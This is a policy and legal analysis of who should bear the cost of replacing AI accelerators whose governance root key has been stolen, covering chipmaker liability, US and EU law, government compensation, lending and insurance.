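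A cap would make the risk more manageable. It could limit the payment for each chip to its remaining value, or the total payment to a share of the maker's annual revenue. The advantage of a per-chip limit is that the bill still grows with the number of chips on a key. Dividing the reference fleet between ten keys would cut the cost of a single theft from $39 billion to $3.9 billion. The average loss over many years might not fall, because there would be ten keys to steal. But the maker would be much more likely to survive each theft, provided it kept the keys apart.

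A safe harbour would reduce or remove liability for makers that met a published security standard. The standard could require offline key storage, several independent signers, a tested spare key, outside audits and a report of any suspected theft within days. A maker that did all this might still lose its key to a foreign intelligence service, and full liability might not have led it to take any other useful precaution.

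Complete protection would give a maker little reason to do more than the standard required, even if it knew of a cheap improvement. Auditors can also miss things, especially when the company they are auditing pays them. A partial safe harbour would be better. A maker that met the standard could supply replacements at production cost, while one that fell short would supply them free and pay for the other parts and the installation. The difference would be about $15.5 billion for the reference fleet. The reporting rule would give a maker a reason to report a theft, because it would lose the protection if it hid one.

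### American courts would look to the contract

No American statute sets out who must pay when someone steals a governance key. An owner could try to sue the chipmaker in tort, the area of law covering wrongs such as negligence. The main obstacle is the economic loss rule, which usually prevents a business from suing in tort when a product has harmed only itself and the buyer's finances.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc.* (1986). Faulty design or assembly had damaged the turbines of four oil tankers, and the companies that had chartered the ships sued the turbine maker for more than $8 million in repairs and lost income. The Court ruled unanimously against them, holding that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty in tort to prevent a product from damaging itself.

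The Court accepted that strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, should fall on the party best able to protect people from dangerous equipment. But it thought businesses needed less protection from financial loss, because they can buy insurance and negotiate a warranty, and they pay less if they accept a weaker one. The Court warned that without a limit on liability for such losses, contract law would "drown in a sea of tort".

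It also worried about where the claims would end. If the charterers could recover their losses, the companies that subchartered the ships might sue as well, followed by the charterers' customers. AI data centres have a similar chain. A neocloud buys the racks, an AI developer rents them, and thousands of businesses pay for the developer's models. All of them could lose money if the racks stopped working, and a chipmaker would struggle to predict the total.

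*East River* is a maritime law decision, and state law would govern most disputes over data-centre chips. Most states have a similar rule, though the exceptions differ. The owner of a compromised accelerator would have an even harder case than the charterers, because the charterers' turbines had physically broken.

A tort claim would be more promising if a thief's firmware damaged something else, such as equipment the owner bought separately. Damage to another part of the same rack might not be enough, since the U.S. Supreme Court treated each turbine and its components as a single product. Many states also allow some fraud claims, which could matter if the maker knew about the theft and kept selling the chips.

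### What Nvidia's terms promise

If the contract doesn't limit the seller's liability, a buyer who wins a warranty claim under American law can recover lost profits as well as repair costs. But sellers are allowed to exclude much of this liability, and Nvidia does so in its published terms.

Nvidia's warranty page for its own-brand products limits total liability, in contract or tort, to the amount the customer paid Nvidia for the product. For the reference fleet, a full refund would come to $35 billion at the rack prices used here, well above the fleet's $24 billion book value after two years. The bigger obstacle is showing that Nvidia owes anything. Hardware warranties usually cover faults in materials and workmanship for a fixed period, and a chip whose key leaks two years after delivery had no such fault when it left the factory. An owner could argue that the lack of a spare key was a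 design defect, but the warranty might not cover design.

Many owners buy their racks from server manufacturers and pay Nvidia nothing directly, so a liability limit based on payments to Nvidia might leave them with nothing to claim from it. They would have to rely on the server manufacturer's warranty, and the manufacturer would then have to recover the money from Nvidia under its own contract.

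Nvidia's warranty for the DGX Spark, a desktop computer, limits the remedy to repair or replacement, possibly with refurbished parts, and excludes lost profits, loss of use and the cost of buying a substitute. If the contract for a GB300 rack had the same wording and covered a stolen key, Nvidia would have to repair or replace the hardware but wouldn't have to pay for the weeks offline.

Large customers may have better terms. Nvidia applies its standard conditions unless an individual sales agreement sets different ones, and the documentation for its DGX data-centre systems refers to the terms of sale for the limit on liability. Its agreements with hyperscalers are private, but hyperscalers have more bargaining power than a neocloud competing for scarce racks.

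Buyers could ask for a clause requiring the chipmaker to supply a new chip if an authority orders the old one out of service because of a stolen key. If the yearly chance of that were 0.1%, the clause would cost the chipmaker an average of $48 a year for a chip with a book value of $48,000. Nvidia would want to charge more because all the claims would arrive at once, but even several times that amount would be small compared with the price of the chip.

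### Could the EU order a recall?

European authorities will be able to come closer to forcing replacement. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for products with digital elements, including hardware components sold separately. These rules would normally cover an AI accelerator. Under Article 54 (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman), a national authority that finds a product in breach must require the responsible company to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it within a reasonable period.

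The procedure begins when an authority has reason to think that a product presents a "significant cybersecurity risk". Springlex's *Article 54* defines this as a high likelihood of an incident that could have a severe negative impact. A stolen key that lets outsiders install hostile firmware could easily meet that definition. A key that only lets owners evade export controls fits less well, because the owner's own systems may not be in danger.

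The authority would also have to show that the chip broke the rules. It could point to the Act's requirement that makers be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates, since no update can restore control over a chip with a single fixed root key. A chip that met every requirement might still be recalled. *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022) included a separate procedure for compliant products that still present a significant risk, and the final law kept such a procedure.

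This power doesn't cover a compromise in December 2026, because although the Act entered into force on December 10, 2024, its main provisions apply only from December 11, 2027. Products already on the market by then are largely exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, so the Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia has already sold in Europe would mostly be exempt. Chips that a company makes only for its own data centres, such as many of Google's TPUs, probably fall outside the Act too, because the company never puts them on the market.

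A recall order would also leave two practical problems. It would bind the maker, importer or distributor but not the owner, who could refuse to return a working accelerator. And the Act doesn't give business owners a right to a free replacement, so they would still have to argue with the seller about the cost.

The EU's new product liability law is even less useful to them. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) covers damage suffered by natural persons, which excludes companies. According to the European Parliament's summary, people can claim for injury and for some damage to property or data. The chart *EU Product Liability Directive 101* adds that damage to the defective product itself doesn't count.

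Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The directive now treats software as a product, which will help some consumers. But a cloud company with 10,000 compromised accelerators would still have to rely on its contract or other national law.

### Could the maker afford it?

Nvidia could pay to replace the reference fleet. Nvidia (2026) reported net income of $120.1 billion for its latest full financial year, which ended in January 2026, and held $62.6 billion in cash and marketable securities. The $39 billion bill is about a third of that year's profit. Net income rose to about $226 billion over the four quarters to October 2026, part of which came from gains on Nvidia's investments in other companies.

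| Fleet and price basis | Bill | Share of profit over four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 chips, market price | $39 billion | 17% |
| 500,000 chips, Nvidia parts at production cost | $15.5 billion | 7% |
| 4 million chips, market price | $316 billion | 140% |
| 4 million chips, Nvidia parts at production cost | $124 billion | 55% |

Cash would not be a serious problem in the reference case either. At the end of July 2026, Nvidia had $56.6 billion in cash and marketable debt securities, plus $42.8 billion in marketable shares. Over the following quarter and the one just ended, it paid shareholders about $54 billion through dividends and share buybacks. Suspending those payments for less than five months would pay for the whole replacement.

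A bill of $316 billion would be harder for Nvidia to pay. It is larger than the company's net assets, which were $229 billion in July. Shilov puts Nvidia's existing commitments to suppliers and customers at another $540 billion, of which $390 billion is for supplies. Nvidia would normally meet those from future sales, but customers might delay orders after a theft, just as the replacement bill arrived. Spreading the payments over several years, or charging Nvidia only the production cost, would make it much more likely to keep paying.

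Smaller chipmakers could afford far less. AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in AI GPUs, made a profit of about $4.3 billion in 2025, so the reference bill would equal nine years of profit at that rate. Fleets of AMD chips are smaller, but replacing just 100,000 chips at GB300 prices would cost $7.9 billion, nearly two years of profit. AMD's gross margin is also lower than Nvidia's, at around 50%. If the racks cost half their selling price to make, replacing 100,000 chips would still take about a year's profit. AMD's earnings have probably risen since 2025, which would shorten these periods.

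A start-up with one successful chip might have no profit. It can't lose more than it owns, so if a $1 billion bill would bankrupt it, an $8 billion bill would give it no more reason to prevent a compromise. Making such a company liable would do little to improve its security, and its customers might recover only a small part of their money, as the carmakers did from Takata.

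## Should governments compensate owners, or should owners bear the loss?

If the chipmaker doesn't pay, the government that orders a replacement should normally pay for the working life left in the old chips, and owners should bear the cost of the weeks offline. For the reference fleet, replaced in stages, that would cost taxpayers about $20 billion and owners about $3 billion. If the government itself lost the key, it should pay for both. American constitutional law would probably require payment if owners had to surrender their chips, but perhaps not if they only had to switch them off.

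### The case for each side

The owner of a compromised accelerator gives up a working machine to make other people safer. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court said that the government should not force a few people to bear a burden that, in fairness, the whole public should bear. Fair compensation would also give owners less reason to hide chips or sell them abroad, and its cost would discourage governments from ordering needless replacements.

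On the other hand, owners buy accelerators to make money and already accept many business risks. A 0.1% yearly chance of replacement costs the owner of a two-year-old chip about $48 a year on average. A B300 rented out 80% of the time brought in about $76,000 a year at the rents of late November 2026, so a tiny increase in rent would cover the risk. Much of the compensation would also go to a few very rich companies. Buyers who knew that taxpayers would cover the whole loss would have less reason to insist on a spare key.

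Owners can only price in a risk they know about, though. A company that bought H100s in 2023 could not have allowed for a replacement order under rules that didn't exist. The argument for making owners pay is much stronger for chips they bought after a law had set out the terms. The average loss is also a poor guide to timing, since a neocloud whose chips all depend on one key would probably lose nothing for years and then its whole fleet at once.

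### If the government required the mechanism or lost the key

Owners have a stronger claim to compensation if the law required chips to include the mechanism, because they could not have bought a chip without it. The government could still try to recover some of the compensation from a chipmaker that had been free to choose a safer design. The owners' claim is weaker if the mechanism was optional and they paid for it because it protected their own data.

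If a government agency lost a key that only it held, the government should compensate owners for the lost computing as well as the hardware. Otherwise the agency would pay nothing for its carelessness, which would cost owners billions of dollars.

American owners might struggle to win compensation in court. The constitutional right to compensation covers property the government deliberately takes, not losses caused by carelessly letting a thief copy a key. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence claims against the government but excludes those based on decisions that involve policy judgement. Government lawyers would probably argue that decisions about guarding a national key fall within that exception.

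In 2017 hackers used EternalBlue, a tool widely believed to have leaked from the US National Security Agency, in the NotPetya attack. The White House put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion, and the companies affected bore it themselves or claimed on their insurance. A law that gives a government agency control of a root key should therefore commit the government to compensating owners if the agency loses the key.

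### An order to surrender the chips

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". The clearest case is physical seizure. The Supreme Court case *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a federal programme, meant to support prices, that required California raisin growers to hand over 47% of their crop one year and 30% the next without charge. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them the raisins' market value, about $480,000, plus a penalty of just over $200,000.

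The Court sided with the family. It held that the government has the same duty to pay when it takes someone's car as when it takes their home, and that the payment is normally the property's market value at the time of the taking. An order to hand over accelerators would fit this rule well.

The government might reply that it took the raisins to use them, whereas it would only scrap the chips. Courts addressed this point in recent cases about bump stocks, which are attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used them to kill 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017, the government gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender their bump stocks and paid no compensation.

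Bump stock owners sued, and Judge Smith of the Court of Federal Claims ruled in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2025) that they had a plausible claim for a physical taking. Smith reasoned that a legal demand backed by penalties was enough, even though no official had come to collect the devices. In June 2026, in the same case, Smith allowed a similar claim by Slide Fire, a manufacturer that said it had destroyed more than 85,000 bump stocks worth $350 to $1,200 each, to proceed. On those figures, the claim would be worth $30 million to $102 million.

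Neither ruling awarded money, and a higher court could disagree. *CFC govt ordering destruction of bump stocks could be a physical taking* (2026), a legal commentary on the June ruling, notes that a federal district court found a state ban on bump stocks was not a taking.

Even owners who won might not recover all their losses. As Smith explains, courts pay for the property but not for lost profits. When the government took over a General Motors warehouse in the 1940s, the company could not claim for the damage to its business. If an authority seized the whole reference fleet on the first day, it would owe about $24 billion, using book value as a guide to market value. The owners' hardware and computing losses would be about $35 billion at market rents, $11 billion more than their compensation.

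Owners and the government would also dispute the chips' value. Courts generally ignore a fall in price caused by the government's own plan to take the property. But the government could argue that the theft had made the chips less valuable before any government order. Owners could point out that customers were still renting the chips.

### An order to switch off or modify the chips

Courts are much less likely to require payment if the government lets owners keep the hardware but bars them from running it. They usually apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), under which they weigh the economic harm to the owner, how far the rule upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action.

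When land loses all its economic value, a stricter rule applies and the government normally has to pay. Courts have occasionally applied this rule to movable property, but the U.S. Supreme Court has said that owners of such property should expect that new regulations might make it worthless. A 95% loss does not count as total, and the owner of a disabled rack can still sell its power shelves, cooling parts and scrap metal. A court would therefore probably apply the *Penn Central* test even to a permanent shutdown.

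Owners could make a good argument under that test if they had lost more than 90% of their investment in chips that were lawful when they bought them. The government would stress the danger to the public. It could more easily defend a shutdown that lasted only until replacements arrived. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Owners in the reference case would wait an average of only 21 weeks for replacements.

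A ban on using unmodified chips is the least likely to require compensation, provided that owners can afford the modification, which might be fitting an external monitoring device. If no modification could restore control, the ban would have the same effect as a permanent shutdown, and a court should treat it as one.

| Order | Main legal question | Would the government have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
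| Surrender or destroy the chips | Is it a physical taking? | Probably, at market value |
| Switch them off permanently | How do the *Penn Central* factors balance? | Uncertain |
| Switch them off until replacements arrive | The same | Probably not |
| Stop using them unless modified | Can owners afford a modification that works? | Probably not, if they can |

These rules could encourage a government to choose the wrong remedy. A surrender order might cost the government $24 billion and a shutdown order nothing, but a shutdown would leave half a million working chips with uncompensated owners. A government that wanted to remove the danger permanently would do better to pay for the chips and destroy them.

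### Could an emergency remove the duty to pay?

In December 1941, as Japanese troops approached Manila, the US Army blew up oil depots there. It later paid for the fuel and vehicles it had used or destroyed, but not for the depots. The US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (Vinson, 1952) that the oil companies had no right to compensation for the depots, because the Army had destroyed them to stop an enemy from using them and had not taken them for its own use. Vinson compared the demolition to pulling down houses to stop a fire from spreading through a city.

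The government could make the same argument about accelerators that an enemy was about to capture or was already using through a stolen key. The argument would be much weaker in peacetime, especially if the authority planned to let most chips run for months while their owners waited for replacements. Vinson also wrote that no rigid rule separates wartime losses that deserve compensation from those that don't. Two justices dissented, arguing that the public should pay whenever the government sacrifices someone's property for the war effort.

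The government sometimes also avoids payment by invoking its police power, the general authority to protect health and safety. The Court of Federal Claims first dismissed the bump-stock claims on this ground. The appeals court declined to adopt that reasoning in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), because nearly everything a government does for the public could count as protecting it, which might eliminate the duty to pay. The government dropped the argument from the revived case in 2025.

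### Could Congress give notice in advance?

The owners in *McCutchen* lost for a different reason. Congress had banned most machine guns in 1986, before anyone made their bump stocks, and the owners accepted for the case that the ban covered the devices. The court therefore held that they never had a right to keep them. The claims revived only after the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that bump stocks were not machine guns.

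Congress could use the same reasoning to reduce the cost of a future replacement by passing a law that requires owners to give up any accelerator whose root key an independent body has declared compromised. People who bought chips after that would know the terms. The law would have to be specific, because *McCutchen* distinguishes a precise ban from a statute that only sets out a broad goal. A general power to make AI chips secure might not be enough.

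Even a precise law might not remove the right to compensation. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state cannot defeat a claim just because the owner acquired his land after the restriction took effect. In *Horne*, the government argued that the growers gave up some of their raisins in return for permission to sell the rest, but the Court held that selling ordinary produce is not a special privilege that the government can grant on such terms. It distinguished an earlier case about dangerous pesticides, and litigating which of the two cases applies to AI accelerators would be expensive.

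A new law would also do little about chips already in service. When Congress banned machine guns in 1986, it let people keep the ones they already owned, partly to avoid a large compensation bill, according to Smith. Exempting existing accelerators would save money in the same way, but it would leave the compromised chips running.

### Who could issue the order?

No American statute clearly lets an agency order private owners nationwide to surrender or switch off accelerators because of a stolen root key, though several existing powers cover parts of the problem.

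The president can use the Defense Production Act to give replacement orders priority, but the Act's power to requisition private property expired in 1953. An emergency alone would not give the president that power. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it.

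The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president, after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad, block dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. It might cover a hostile company's chips in an American data centre, but it is poorly suited to an American company running its own chips at home. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, can order civilian government agencies to disconnect unsafe equipment, as it did with some Ivanti network devices in 2024, but it has no such power over private companies such as Microsoft or CoreWeave. Export law mainly controls where chips go and who may receive them.

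Congress would need to pass a new statute to require domestic owners to replace compromised accelerators. The statute should name a body, independent of whoever held the key, to decide whether a key is compromised. It should also give inspectors a right of entry, set penalties large enough to matter to the owner of a $5 million rack, and fund compensation. The March text of the Chip Security Act would not require domestic replacement, because it concerns chips sent abroad. Until Congress acted, the government could use its own contracts to require uncompromised chips from its suppliers and offer other owners money to replace theirs.

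### What could foreign owners claim?

A foreign company with chips in the United States can normally claim compensation there. American owners can also claim when the US government takes property they own abroad. Foreign owners of chips outside the United States have a much weaker claim.

*Atamirzayeva v. United States* (Bryson, 2008) concerned an Uzbek woman who owned a cafeteria beside the US embassy in Tashkent. She said that local authorities had demolished it in 1999 at the embassy's request. The appeals court dismissed her claim because she had no connection with the United States. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Garre, Tenpas and Kovacs), filed against her further appeal, pointed out that the court had not decided what kind of connection would have been enough.

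In a later case, *Paktin Construction Company v. USA* (2021), an Afghan builder told the U.S. Court of Federal Claims that the US Army had kept its equipment after ending a contract. PubKGroup, a legal publisher, reports that the builder's long history of contracts with the US government satisfied the court's test of "substantial connections". A Gulf cloud company with a large American subsidiary and US government customers might also pass this test, but one that had only bought Nvidia racks through a local dealer probably wouldn't.

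The foreign owner might also have to show that the United States was responsible. If the United States asked Malaysia to order the replacement, it could argue that Malaysia had made the decision. Holders of Puerto Rican bonds lost a claim because the United States did not have enough coercive control over the board that had cut the bonds' value, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *Dinh v. United States*. But in the 1950s a court held the United States liable after the Philippine government readily agreed to a US request to block the export of a company's radar equipment.

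Owners could instead claim compensation from the country that issued the order. In June 2026 a Copenhagen court ordered the Danish state to pay the network company TDC NET $12 million for the forced removal of Huawei equipment. Xu (2026), in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*, reports that the court thought the removal went beyond regulation. The amount is small, but the decision shows that a government may have to pay even when it acts for security reasons.

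Many countries have also signed investment treaties that let foreign investors take a government to international arbitration. These treaties normally protect only investments in the territory of the country being sued. An American company whose data centre was seized abroad could bring a claim if the United States had such a treaty with the country that seized it, but a Singaporean company normally could not bring one against the United States over chips in Singapore.

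Huawei's case against Sweden is the best-known test of such a claim in a dispute about technology and security. In October 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator banned Huawei from supplying new 5G networks and required operators to remove existing Huawei equipment by 2025, according to Total Telecom's *Huawei loses round two of 5G dispute in Sweden*. In its *Request for Arbitration*, Huawei sought compensation under an investment agreement for all its losses. Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden’s Request To Bifurcate Huawei’s 5G Ban Claim* (2023) reports that the tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, refused to consider Sweden's objections separately from the main dispute.

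ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) records that the tribunal held its hearing from November 25 to December 5, 2024. No award appears to be public yet. Any decision may be only a partial guide, because Huawei was the supplier that Sweden distrusted. An owner of compromised accelerators would have a more sympathetic claim, as an innocent customer losing its own equipment.

### When lenders and lessors share the loss

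Many neoclouds buy accelerators with borrowed money and offer the chips as security, so the lender can sell them if the borrower stops paying. CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion this way in 2023 and $7.5 billion in 2024. The security usually includes customers' rental contracts for the chips. A replacement order would remove the chips and stop the rent, damaging both kinds of security at once.

This could quickly become a problem. Suppose a neocloud buys 100 GB300 racks at August 2026 prices for $568 million, including installation, and borrows $400 million of that. It repays $80 million a year for five years, plus 10% interest. After two years it owes $240 million, or 70% of the $341 million book value of the racks, which secure the loan. Suppose the loan agreement limits this ratio to 80%.

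Writing off 13 racks would push the debt to 81% of the remaining value and put the company in breach of its loan, even if it had never missed a payment. The lender could then demand full repayment. If the company had to write off all 100 racks, it would still owe about $104 million in repayments and interest over the following year, with no rent coming in. A breach of one loan often counts as a breach of the borrower's other loans, so a company could fail even if most of its chips were sound.

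Compensation of $341 million would repay the lender and leave the owner $101 million. With half that amount, the lender would lose about $70 million and the owner would get nothing. Even full compensation might not be enough to rebuild the business. If the neocloud borrowed another $400 million, it would still be $67 million short of the price of 100 new racks, though it could restore the same computing capacity with fewer Vera Rubin racks.

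Lenders may have their own right to compensation. In *Armstrong*, suppliers who had not been paid for materials used in unfinished navy boats held liens on the boats. The government had to compensate them when it took the boats and made the liens unenforceable. But compensation can come too late to help a borrower. The bump-stock owners sued in March 2019, and more than seven years later, when the neocloud's whole loan would already have been due, the court was still deciding which claims could proceed.

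Leasing can shift the loss from the owner to the user. The leasing company buys the racks, and the user pays for them over several years. In 2025, for example, investors arranged up to $20 billion for a company that would buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI. Many equipment leases require the user to keep paying even if the equipment stops working. A user with such a lease could have to pay for racks it was no longer allowed to run, while a customer that rented computing by the hour could stop paying when the service stopped.

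The lessor also depends on the racks' value when the lease ends. It may obtain a residual-value guarantee, in which the user or another company promises to cover any shortfall below an agreed value. Suppose a guarantor promises that a $5.68 million rack will be worth $2 million after three years. If a replacement order leaves only $300,000 worth of parts, the guarantor owes $1.7 million per rack, or $1.7 billion for 1,000 racks. Some guarantees have a cap or cover only working equipment, which could push the loss back onto the lessor.

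These guarantees can also make it harder to see who carries the risk. Meta gave one to the investors in its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, although it covers the value of the campus and not the chips. An authority deciding who needs help would have to examine the loans, leases and guarantees as well as who the owner is.

### How much should the government pay?

The table compares four levels of compensation for the reference fleet, assuming that the authority replaces it in stages and the chipmaker pays nothing.

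| The government pays for | Public cost | Fairness | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and lost computing | $23 billion | Owners lose nothing, and taxpayers bear all the risk of a profitable business | Owners cooperate but have little reason to prepare for an outage |
| Hardware only | $20 billion | Owners bear $3 billion | Owners have a reason to keep backups and restore service quickly |
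| Half the hardware | $10 billion | Harsh on owners who bought without warning | Buyers demand safer key designs, but owners with large debts may resist |
| Nothing | None | A few companies pay for everyone's security | Owners may hide chips, and the authority may order a replacement too readily |

The best general rule is for the government to pay for the hardware but not for lost computing. This is close to what the Constitution would probably require for a surrender order, and lost computing is the part of the loss that owners can do most to reduce. Paying half would be reasonable for chips bought after a specific law had set those terms, if the courts allowed it. The government should pay in full, including for lost computing, only if it lost the key.

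The public cost could be much lower if the chipmaker contributed. If Nvidia supplied its parts at production cost, owners would save about $23.5 billion, slightly more than their whole loss, so taxpayers might have to pay nothing. Taxpayers could still have to pay if the chipmaker was not liable or was too small to cover the loss.

Any help beyond the value of the hardware should go to owners who might otherwise fail. A chip programme could set a size limit, as the Huawei programme did, and reserve its emergency loans for small cloud companies. For the neocloud with 100 racks, a quick loan to cover the $104 million it owes over the next year could prevent bankruptcy. Large companies such as Microsoft and Google could wait for compensation.

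## How could the money be set aside before a compromise happens?

Even if the chipmaker, the government and the owners agree on how to divide the bill, they might not have the cash when a key leaks. Saving the whole amount would be slow and wasteful, and insurers could cover only a small part of it. It would be cheaper to keep a few billion dollars ready for the first months, make the chipmaker post security for a larger sum, and pass a law beforehand that has the government guarantee the rest. During a chip shortage, a contract for factory output would be worth more than extra cash.

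| Method | Who pays in the end | When the cash is available | What happens if it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on each chip sold | Mostly buyers, through higher prices | At once, up to what the fund has collected | Owners wait, or the government lends to the fund |
| Deposit returned when the chip retires | Owners, who lose the use of their money | When an owner surrenders a chip | Someone else must pay for the new chips |
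| Bond posted by the maker | The maker, and partly its customers | Within weeks, if nobody disputes the claim | The maker owes the rest, if it is solvent |
| Insurance | Buyers of policies, through premiums | After the insurer accepts the claim | Owners bear losses above the policy limit |
| Government guarantee | Taxpayers, unless the government charges a fee | At once, if a law already permits the spending | Congress has to vote more money |

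### How much could a levy raise?

A 1% levy on a $5 million rack raises $50,000, so it would cover the $35 billion hardware bill for the reference fleet only after 700,000 racks had been sold. Those racks would hold about 50 million chips, a hundred times as many as the fleet has. At sales of 2,000 racks a week, raising the money would take nearly seven years, and owners would have retired many of the earliest chips by then.

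Ignoring interest, a 1% levy raises only enough to replace 1% of the chips it is charged on. The fund would hold $5.2 billion after its first year, enough for 1,040 racks, or about 75,000 chips. It could pay to replace every chip covered by a compromised key only if that key covered no more than 1% of the chips sold since the levy began. Chips sold earlier would make the shortfall worse, because they could also need replacing but no levy was collected on them.

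Waiting for the fund to grow doesn't help much, because the number of chips grows too. Epoch AI notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all AI computing capacity even if chips lasted forever. Savings from earlier years would therefore be small compared with the cost of replacing recent chips. A 10% levy would raise $35 billion in about eight months, but it would add $500,000 to the price of every rack and cost buyers $52 billion a year for an event that might never happen.

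### Deposits and bonds

Under a deposit scheme, the buyer might pay an extra 5% (about $3,500) per chip and get it back once a certified recycler confirms that the chip has been destroyed. The deposits on the reference fleet would come to $1.7 billion, but that money would already belong to the owners. If the scheme spent other owners' deposits on replacement chips, it couldn't refund those owners later.

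A deposit is more useful for keeping track of chips, because owners would have a reason to record where each one was and anyone buying a used chip would want the deposit transferred too. Deposits on one year's sales would total $26 billion and earn about $1 billion a year in interest at 4%. If the scheme kept that interest, it would in effect be charging owners a levy.

With a bond, the chipmaker provides the security. It could put government bonds in a trust, obtain a bank guarantee, or pay a surety company to cover the cost if the chipmaker failed to. A surety that pays a claim normally tries to recover the money from the chipmaker. Security held by an independent trustee would still be available if the chipmaker went bankrupt.

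Nvidia held enough cash and marketable debt in July 2026 to put $35 billion in trust. If the money earned 4% in trust and could have earned 10% elsewhere, setting it aside would cost Nvidia $2.1 billion a year. A start-up with 100,000 chips that rely on one root key would need to set aside $7 billion, which it almost certainly couldn't raise.

Regulators could reduce this problem by basing the bond on the largest number of chips that share a key. With ten separate keys, Nvidia's bond for the reference fleet would fall to $3.5 billion. The start-up would need $350 million if each key covered 5,000 chips. Unlike a flat levy, this bond would save a maker money as soon as it adopted the safer design.

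### What would a fair premium be?

The simplest insurance premium equals the expected loss, which is the yearly chance of a compromise multiplied by its cost. At an assumed chance of 1%, the premium for the reference fleet would be $350 million a year, or $700 per chip.

| Assumed yearly chance | Premium for the fleet | Premium per chip | Five years' premiums as a share of the chip's price |
|---|---|---|---|
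| 0.1% | $35 million | $70 | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | $175 million | $350 | 2.5% |
| 1% | $350 million | $700 | 5% |
| 5% | $1.75 billion | $3,500 | 25% |

The 1% levy also raises about $700 per chip, but the buyer pays it only once. It would match the expected loss over a five-year life only if the yearly chance of a compromise were about 0.2%. Covering only the chip's remaining value would roughly halve the premium, because straight-line book value averages half the purchase price over the chip's life.

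Private investors would demand much more than the expected loss to cover this risk. Some insurers protect themselves against very large claims by selling catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn a high return but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* describes one that the insurer Beazley issued in December 2025 to cover cyber losses. Its safest portion had a 0.98% yearly chance of paying out and an expected loss of 0.82%, and investors received 7% a year, or 8.5 times the expected loss.

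The rating agency AM Best found multiples of 5.1 to 8.5 on the latest cyber bonds, compared with an average of 2.97 on property bonds, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. At the cyber multiples, covering the reference fleet against a 1% annual chance of compromise would cost $1.8 billion to $3.0 billion a year, or about $3,600 to $6,000 per chip.

### One key, one enormous claim

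Insurance usually works because losses happen to different people at different times. If 500,000 chips each had an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, an insurer could expect about 5,000 failures, and the number would almost always fall between 4,800 and 5,200. The insurer could pay for them from that year's premiums and would need only a small reserve.

If all the chips depend on one key, the average loss is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $35 billion in the other. At $350 million a year in premiums, saving that much would take a century. Adding more owners wouldn't spread the risk if their chips used the same key. The insurer would have to cover many keys that a single thief was unlikely to steal together.

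Cyber insurers call this accumulation risk, and they already worry about it for cloud services and widely used software. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026) puts worldwide cyber premiums at $15.3 billion in 2024, less than half the reference hardware bill. It cites one anecdotal estimate that a large company can buy about $750 million of cover, enough for 150 GB300 racks. Buying from several insurers may spread the risk less than it seems, because insurers passed half to three-quarters of premiums to reinsurers (which insure the insurers) in 2022–24, and five reinsurers dominate the business.

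Catastrophe bonds couldn't fill the gap either. Cyber bonds of the main type provided only $1.235 billion of cover at the end of 2025, and in November 2026 Beazley was seeking at least another $200 million (Evans, 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*). The whole catastrophe bond market, including bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, was $64.5 billion (Artemis, *Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Dashboard*), so the reference bill would use more than half of it.

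Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, reports that a September study by that reinsurer and the London School of Economics judged extreme accumulations of cyber losses too large for private companies to carry. Insurers have dealt with smaller shared failures. Willard (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*, gives an estimate of insured losses from a recent outage of $100 million to $1 billion. Even the top of that range is about 3% of the reference bill.

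### Would an existing policy pay?

An owner whose insurance has a large general limit could still have much less cover for a root key compromise. The insurer Chubb (2021) sets separate limits, deductibles and cost-sharing for "widespread events", which include attacks through trusted, certified software. Malicious firmware signed with a stolen root key would probably count as a widespread event.

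Insurers usually exclude war, which matters because a foreign intelligence service is a likely thief of the root key. Global Finance suggests that a pervasive attack would probably be state-sponsored and so fall outside standard policies. But the wording of exclusions varies. Chubb's *A better way to define and insure systemic cyber events* explains that the insurer's exclusion doesn't depend on later deciding whether a state was behind the attack, so a peacetime theft by a government might still be covered.

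Infrastructure exclusions may also be an obstacle. Global Reinsurance reports that the broker Lockton Re found them inconsistent across the market. The UK has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024, which could give an insurer there another reason to dispute a claim.

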